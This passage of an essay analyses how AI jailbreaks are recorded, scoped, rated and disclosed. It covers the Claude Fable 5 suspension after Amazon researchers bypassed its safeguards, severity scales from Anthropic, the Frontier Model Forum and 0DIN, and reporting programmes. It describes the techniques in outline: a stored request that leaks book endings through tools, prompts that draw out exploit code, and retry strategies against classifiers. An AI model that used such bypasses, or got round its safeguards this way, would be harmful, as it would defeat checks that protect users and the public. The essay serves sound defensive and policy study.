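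Jailbreaks mostly fall outside these systems. OpenAI (2025) excludes them from its policy on assigning CVE numbers, and it generally doesn't assign numbers to flaws on its own servers either. NVIDIA argues that CVE records should describe applications and frameworks, and that a model's susceptibility to attack is a statistical behaviour rather than a vulnerability. A working group on AI similarly told the CVE Board that most issues arise in applications of models, not in the models. Jailbreaks may not belong on the CVE list, but developers still need some record of which configurations a jailbreak affects.

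Such a record could borrow the statuses more easily than the version ranges. Programmers save each change to their code as a commit. If one commit introduces a faulty line and a later one removes it, the versions in between contain that line, so nobody has to attack each of them to check. OSV's *A distributed vulnerability database for Open Source* shows a record for Buildah, a tool for building software containers, that marks a flaw as introduced at version 0 and fixed at version 1.25.0. For languages without a central package registry, OSV's *Introducing broad C/C++ support* recommends using ranges of commits.

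Model weights also have a history, but it doesn't support such ranges. Training adjusts huge numbers of weights together, so nobody can point to a line that makes Ana's request work and then check whether the next version still contains it. The request could work on Quill 3 and Quill 4 but fail on Quill 3.5. Old weaknesses can also return. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that the newest proprietary models made memory and integer errors that their predecessors had avoided, and they advise developers to rerun security checks after every change of model.

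Some defects in model files spread the way faulty code does. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) starts from security reports about models, including files with hidden malicious code that runs when someone loads them, and traces related models and the software that uses them. If a derived model's file still contains the code, a scan can find it. No such scan exists for Ana's jailbreak. A shared ancestor makes the jailbreak more likely to work on a related model, but someone has to test it by sending the request to that model.

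### Presumption and proof

On a precautionary view, a company that confirms a jailbreak on Quill 4 should presume that related builds are affected until it has tested them. Attackers will try the jailbreak on those builds without waiting for proof that it works, and a few failed replays are weak evidence that a build is safe. The company can also test the builds more easily than outsiders can, because it can see which layer stopped each attempt.

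Chang and colleagues' experiments partly support this view, because a prompt that nearly always worked on one model rarely failed almost completely on another built with the same data recipe. But the models were small, and nobody had trained one to resist prompts that worked on another, as a company might do between releases.

Evidence is most important when someone wants to name a product in public, because a false claim can hurt the maker's business and send users to a rival that nobody has tested. Even in Chang and colleagues' experiments, many strong prompts worked less reliably on a related model, so a claim that a jailbreak works just as well on another build would often be wrong. Presuming that another build is vulnerable is also of little use if it means only that some jailbreak works on it, since that doesn't help a company decide what to fix first.

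The two views can be reconciled if private warnings and public claims have different standards of proof. A private warning has few downsides, so a reasonable chance that a build is affected is enough to justify one. Warnings often don't reach everyone who needs them. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that recipients don't share reports with other groups by default. A researcher whose jailbreak may affect five companies' models therefore has to contact all five. Longpre and colleagues built a form that can send one report to several organisations. They also found that developers need to know the version and the access channel to fix a flaw, but most forms ask only for the model's name or leave the other details to a free-text field.

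A public statement that a build is affected should rest on a test of that build. Before that, the accurate status is "unknown", or "under investigation" once the company has begun testing. A company that announces "not affected" should meet the same standard and publish the number of tries, the attack budget and the configurations it tested. Otherwise it could clear its product with twenty failed replays, while its critics would need a full set of tests to say it is affected. Severity needs a separate assessment, because a jailbreak can affect many builds and still do little harm.

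### Two wordings of one claim

Ana and the librarian would overstate the results of their 27-configuration test if they wrote, "Our jailbreak breaks Quill, and every assistant built on it is vulnerable." That sentence omits the build, interface, tool configuration and success rate, and it includes assistants they have never tried.

A well-scoped version would cover one of the configurations where the request worked, along with the closest one where it mostly failed:

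"From 1 to 5 June 2026, we tested the 12 May snapshot of Quill 4 through the API, with the library's system prompt and default sampling settings. With the search and email tools on, our stored cast-list request revealed the endings of 14 of 20 detective novels, and the plain question revealed one. Without tools, the cast-list request revealed one. We sent each text once per novel, and two people checked every answer and email. According to the API log, Quill 4 produced each answer. We have published the results for the other 25 configurations, some of which use Quill 3 or Quill 3.5. We haven't tested other versions of Quill, other assistants built on it or other companies' models, so we don't know whether the request works on any of them."

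## The Claude Fable 5 suspension and the rating of jailbreaks

In June 2026 Anthropic shut off two of its models for every customer because the US government had acted on a single jailbreak finding. Amazon researchers had used one technique to get past Claude Fable 5's safeguards. Officials treated this as a national security threat, while Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. Most of the technical detail comes from Anthropic, which had a large commercial interest in the outcome.

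### From release to redeployment

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners, who use it to defend computer systems. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the release several times beforehand and heard no objection.

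On Thursday night Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials to share its researchers' report. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon told Axios that governments often ask its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details of those discussions.

Accounts of Friday 12 June come from unnamed people on both sides. An official said the administration spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source described a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models but no details of the threat. At 5.21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter imposing export controls that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. The company couldn't check nationality in real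 time, so it had cut off all users by about 10 p.m.

An export control is an odd remedy for a jailbreak, because a jailbreak works regardless of the user's nationality. If Anthropic had been able to verify users' nationality, every American user could have continued to use Amazon's technique.

On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July with a new safety classifier.

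### What the researchers showed

According to Anthropic, Amazon's researchers prompted Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's statement of 12 June, which IT-Online printed, was less complete, mentioning a small number of minor, previously known vulnerabilities but no exploit code. It said the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws.

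Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security. After reading it, she told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions ordinary defenders would ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents.

These accounts omit most of what a reader would need to judge the finding, including the number of attempts, the interface, the tools and the result of a plain request. The plain request matters especially here because the technique amounts to asking for help with buggy code, which may not be a disguise at all. If Fable 5 had answered the plainest version of the question just as readily, there would have been no safeguard to bypass. Anthropic later described the behaviour as something the safeguards normally block out of caution, which suggests that there was a safeguard.

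The government's reasoning is known only through unnamed officials and people close to them. They told Axios that the report showed access to parts of the Mythos model that threaten national security. One official said other models were not such a threat because they didn't pass the bar Mythos had set. A source familiar with the government's thinking said the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing it as isolated.

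Anthropic disputed the importance of these outputs but never denied that the researchers got them. On 12 June it wrote of a "potential" jailbreak, and its officials told the administration that the finding revealed no flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. But by 30 June it was calling the technique a method of bypassing the safeguards and had trained a classifier to stop it.

### From one technique to the whole model

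To justify withdrawing Fable 5, officials had to infer that a technique for obtaining some blocked help with security flaws would also let attackers use the model as if it were Mythos 5. The outputs that Anthropic describes don't support that inference, because a technique that makes a model list the flaws in a codebase may be useless for writing ransomware.

Anthropic explains the difference with what it calls a safety margin. It sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a harmful request must be better disguised to get through. A minor jailbreak unlocks only requests within this margin, a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of such behaviours. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and says Amazon's finding falls within it.

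That seems right for the list of vulnerabilities but generous for the exploit code. In a July 2026 post on its cyber safeguards, Anthropic lists exploit development among the high-risk tasks that Fable 5 should refuse, and says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. Code that demonstrates one minor flaw may be far from a usable weapon, but it is closer to exploit development than to routine debugging.

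Officials may have meant only that one gap in new safeguards makes others likely. There is some evidence for this in Hall's statement that the eleven older jailbreaks in 0DIN's collection worked within hours of release. But Anthropic says that its own staff, the US government, the UK's AISI and private groups spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch and found no universal jailbreak.

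FAR.AI's later tests support the same conclusion. It tried 1,000 random combinations of known techniques on Fable 5 and none was a universal jailbreak, so with 95 per cent confidence, fewer than 0.3 per cent of such combinations would be. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, while more than $14,200 of searching on Fable 5 found none. But FAR.AI published on 29 July, and the public had been able to use Fable 5 for only three days before July, so FAR.AI probably tested the new classifier, not the one that Amazon's researchers had bypassed.

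Anthropic had admitted at launch that some jailbreak works on Fable 5, and in its June statement it said that someone would probably find universal jailbreaks eventually. An official who thinks that a model this capable shouldn't be on sale with imperfect safeguards had reason to object on 9 June, without Amazon's report. The order's treatment of Mythos 5 is consistent with that objection. A flaw in Fable 5's classifiers is very little evidence about a model that lacks many of those safeguards by design and went only to selected partners, so the case for suspending Mythos 5 had to rest on what the model can do.

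Anthropic argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt every new release in the industry. This would follow if the rule covered every company's models, since all of them have narrow jailbreaks, but the official quoted by Axios limited the rule to models at Mythos level or above. The two sides mainly disagreed about whether those models need government approval, and Amazon's finding does little to settle that.

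A better argument for the government is that officials who receive a report on a Thursday night can't measure by Friday how far the technique extends, and a short pause limits the damage if it turns out to be universal. But if the government orders a pause for testing, it should say what has to be tested. According to Anthropic, the letter contained no specific details of the concern.

### The same output from other models

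Anthropic's main defence was that the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos. It reports that many weaker models, including GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, also found the flaws Amazon reported. It says that every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, and names eight that did, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

The comparison with GPT-5.5 is about harm. Suppose the ending Ana got from the library's assistant is also on a fan website. She has done little damage, since anyone could have looked it up, but the assistant still broke the library's rule. Similarly, GPT-5.5's ability to find a flaw can't show whether Fable 5's safeguards were supposed to block the request, or whether they did.

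Including harm in the definition of a jailbreak can obscure the difference between bypassing a safeguard and getting harmful output. When Pliny the Liberator claimed a separate jailbreak of Fable 5, an Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak has to get past the core safeguards and also give meaningful help with high-risk activities. By that standard, a complete bypass that yields only harmless text doesn't count. A company may reasonably care most about harmful bypasses, but a harmless one can still reveal a gap in a classifier, which someone else may use to request harmful material.

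Even as an argument about harm, the comparison is limited because it covers the vulnerabilities in the report, and simple flaws can't distinguish a strong model from a weak one. To learn whether the technique gives access to Fable 5's unusual abilities, someone would have to use it on flaws that Mythos 5 finds and other models miss. Anthropic doesn't describe such a test. It also doesn't say how many tries the weaker models had, or whether their prompts pointed to the right part of the code. Some of the vulnerabilities were already known, so the models' training data may have included descriptions of them.

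The defence has a further problem if every company uses it. Five of the eight models that reproduced the exploit code are Anthropic's own, and its competitors could point to them when someone jailbreaks theirs. By that reasoning, each model would add almost no risk beyond the others, even though together they make the help easy to get. FAR.AI draws the opposite conclusion from the same facts, because attackers refused by one model can move to the next. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* concludes that security depends greatly on the weakest advanced models available to attackers.

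### What "over 99 per cent" covers

Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a classifier to recognise the reported behaviour. Anthropic says the classifier blocks "the specific technique described in the Amazon report" in over 99 per cent of cases, and that in a very small fraction of cases the model may still give information too vague to help an attacker. The figure applies only to that technique and to the classifier as it stood at the end of June.

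Anthropic doesn't say what it counts as a case. If testers only replayed Amazon's prompts, the figure applies only to those prompts. If they also rewrote the prompts and moved them to other codebases, it is some evidence about the technique, though weaker if nobody changed the wording in response to the blocks. The number of cases also matters, because a tester would need about 300 blocks in a row to claim with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is above 99 per cent.

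The risk from the remaining 1 per cent depends on whether attempts get through at random. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance, an attacker who tried a hundred times would probably succeed at least once. But a classifier may classify the same text in much the same way every time. The 1 per cent would then consist of particular wordings that nearly always work, and an attacker who found one could keep using it. Anthropic keeps customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days to detect such attempts, which makes long searches riskier for the attacker but doesn't change the block rate.

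A classifier can easily reach a high block rate by blocking more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. Anthropic admits that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but gives no figure for the increase. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had already found the first version too restrictive.

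When a request to Fable 5 is blocked, the app sends it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic says could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit code. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards stop the request, the user may receive much the same output as before. This is consistent with Anthropic's view that the output was never dangerous, but it makes the 99 per cent figure a poor measure of how much harm the fix prevented.

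The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US Department of Commerce, examined both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agree they are "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic's statement is the only source for this verdict. Because the verdict also covers the old safeguards, which Amazon's researchers had bypassed, it doesn't show how much the new classifier improved on them.

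### Anthropic's severity scale

In June the AI industry had no agreed scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, as software developers have for flaws in the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Anthropic proposed a scale when it brought Fable 5 back. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes this as AI companies reaching a conclusion that people who manage software flaws had reached years earlier.

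Anthropic published a draft in July, prepared with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score four things and add up the scores:

- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
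- breadth, the number of distinct targets, tasks or attack types on which the technique works;
- ease of weaponization, meaning how little effort and skill someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack;
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

A jailbreak with no capability gain is rated CJS-0, whatever its other scores would be. Otherwise, its total score sets the lowest rating assessors can give. They might give a higher one if a narrow technique revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, or if no fix was expected soon.

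If Anthropic's comparison with other models is right, Amazon's finding would rate CJS-0. Anthropic had just spent two weeks arguing that the finding gave attackers nothing new, and on its scale that argument decides the rating. Added harm is a sensible thing to measure, but the developer's stake in the result is a reason to want someone else to do the scoring. The rating also wouldn't have predicted Anthropic's response, which was to train a new classifier and accept more false alarms to stop a technique that would rate as informational on its own scale.

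The success rate of a jailbreak affects the score only indirectly. In its first outline of the scale, Anthropic gave a low score for ease of weaponization to a technique that needs skilled prompting and many retries, and a high score to one that works on the first or second try. But a script can retry a prompt a thousand times with almost no human effort, so a prompt that works one time in a hundred may be easy to weaponize if the attacker can recognise a good answer automatically.

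### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. The framework is open for comment until 21 December 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the Forum advises against relying on it before then. This framework too covers only cyber jailbreaks.

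The four criteria closely resemble Anthropic's, and each gets a score from 0 to 3. Capability gain and capability scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood. The total gives a rating from low to critical, but capability gain limits how far the other scores can move it in either direction. A score of zero means that ordinary policies and security ratings are enough to deal with the jailbreak, not that developers should ignore it.

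A jailbreak scores zero for scope if it works for one action or target and nobody can adapt it to others. It scores 3 if it works without redesign in at least two unrelated categories of cyberattack, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing malware. For discovery, it scores zero if the attacker needs a lot of money, privileged access or special infrastructure, and 3 if anyone can look the technique up.

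As Tom's Hardware describes the capability scale, 0 means that the jailbroken model is no improvement on other available models and tools, while 3 means that it performs about as well as it would without safeguards. The two scores therefore use different baselines. This causes no conflict for a very capable model, but a jailbreak that removes every safeguard from a weak model would meet both descriptions, because that model is no better than the alternatives even without safeguards.

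### Counting models instead of tasks

0DIN, the company that pays researchers for jailbreaks, scores them on a different principle. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* gives each technique a score from 0 to 10:

JEF = 10 × (0.25 · BV + 0.15 · BM + 0.3 · RT + 0.3 · FD).

BV is the share of tested vendors whose models are affected, and BM is the share of tested models that are affected. RT is the share of subjects to which the technique can be redirected, and FD is the average quality of the outputs, from 0 to 1. In 0DIN's example, a technique affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects and produces outputs of 80 per cent quality.

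After weighting, the vendors add 1.5 points, the models 1.05, the subjects 2 and output quality 2.4, for a total score of 6.95.

The same technique would score 5.05 if it worked on only one of the ten models and 8.4 if it worked on all ten, so more than half of a high score can come from a single model.

The score also depends on which models the tester includes. Dropping the three unaffected models, which would also remove the two unaffected vendors, would raise the score from 6.95 to 8.4. If the five vendors released five new models that resist the technique, the share of affected models would fall from 7/10 to 7/15 and the score to 6.6, even though the technique would still work as well on the older models. The formula also has no term for the number of attempts, so a technique that works every time can score the same as one that rarely works.

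0DIN guards against one kind of inflation by requiring a technique to work on at least one model other than Grok, Mistral and Command R, which the company considers too prone to break their own rules. This is a rough substitute for a control that sends the same requests without the jailbreak. One of the five standard tests asks for the opening chapter of a Harry Potter novel, which an attacker could buy, so the score clearly isn't meant to measure what a jailbreak adds to existing sources.

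| | Anthropic's draft scale | The Forum's framework | 0DIN's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| What breadth counts | Targets, tasks and attack types | Targets and categories of cyberattack | Vendors, models and subjects |
| What happens if other tools give the same help | Lowest level | Capability gain of zero | No change |
| What a resistant new build changes | Needs its own assessment | Needs its own assessment | Lowers the share of affected models |

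A technique that works on only one model can thus still be broad in Anthropic's sense, and one that works on every model may work for only one task. None of the three takes interfaces or tool configurations into account, so a jailbreak that works only through an API with tools switched on could get the same rating as one that also works in the phone app.

The two meanings of breadth can move a rating in opposite directions. Suppose one technique unlocks the same dangerous ability in ten equally capable models. 0DIN's score rises with each model affected. On the other two scales, each developer could say that the jailbreak adds nothing because the other nine models offer the same help, even though attackers would have had none of that help without the technique. To avoid this, assessors would have to exclude from the comparison any model that the same technique unlocks.

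### Ratings that go out of date

Anthropic illustrates the moving baseline with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. When the flaw became public in December 2021, a jailbreak that made a model find it, when no other tool could, would have been rated high for capability gain. The same jailbreak of a present-day model would be rated zero, even though the model does the same thing, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

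The rating can also rise. If other companies strengthened their safeguards or withdrew their models, a jailbreak that had been redundant would become more useful to attackers. A new build could also raise the rating. Suppose that Amazon's technique deserved zero on Fable 5 because it found only simple flaws. If it still worked on a later model that finds much harder ones, zero would be far too low. A developer that had dropped low-rated techniques from its regression tests would not notice that this one still worked.

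A rating therefore needs to state its date, the build assessed and the alternatives that the assessors considered. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the AI safety company Gray Swan was testing Claude Fable 5.2 by December 2026. Any rating of Amazon's finding on the June system would describe a model and classifiers that Anthropic has since replaced or updated.

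Severity also depends on the deployment. Kumari, in *Explained*, cites Microsoft's view that people should judge a jailbreak by its consequences, such as unauthorised access or automated actions, and not by the technique alone. A single rating for the model is not enough, because a bypass that produces an embarrassing paragraph in a chatbot could delete files if the same model controls a company's systems.

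### Who may report, and to whom

Assessors can rate only the jailbreaks they hear about. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) say that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only developers of leading models with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both companies pay for jailbreaks that yield help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To take part, a researcher has to be accepted, sign a non-disclosure agreement and submit findings, which the company grades against a rubric the researcher can't see.

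Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak and received only an automated reply. The email included redacted evidence that the jailbreak produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon.

The agreements make it harder to learn how far a jailbreak generalises. A researcher who has reported a technique to one company may not be free to tell a second company whose model is also affected. Anthropic's agreement forbids researchers from disclosing jailbreaks outside its programme without express consent, even after the company has fixed them.

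After the suspension, Anthropic opened a different kind of programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, through the reporting platform HackerOne. Submissions are unpaid and require no non-disclosure agreement. Anyone can submit a jailbreak, report it to other companies, and publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference from the weapons programme to outside pressure, since the risks from weapons are no smaller than those from cyber jailbreaks. Anthropic also promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and to share new safeguards for independent testing.

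Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to limit their agreements to harmful outputs and full prompts, with exceptions for warning governments and other affected companies, and to publish their rubrics. For the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade reports by one standard, notify every affected developer at once and set a deadline for publication. They base the proposal on CERT/CC, a centre that has coordinated the reporting of software flaws since 1988. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers, so he knows the current system well but also has a professional interest in more outside testing.

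Amazon didn't have the difficulty being heard that an independent researcher has, and its report reached the White House. It isn't clear whether Anthropic had a chance to examine the finding before then. A clearinghouse could have arranged for someone outside both companies to replay the technique, try it on harder flaws and other models, and send the results to Anthropic and the government together.
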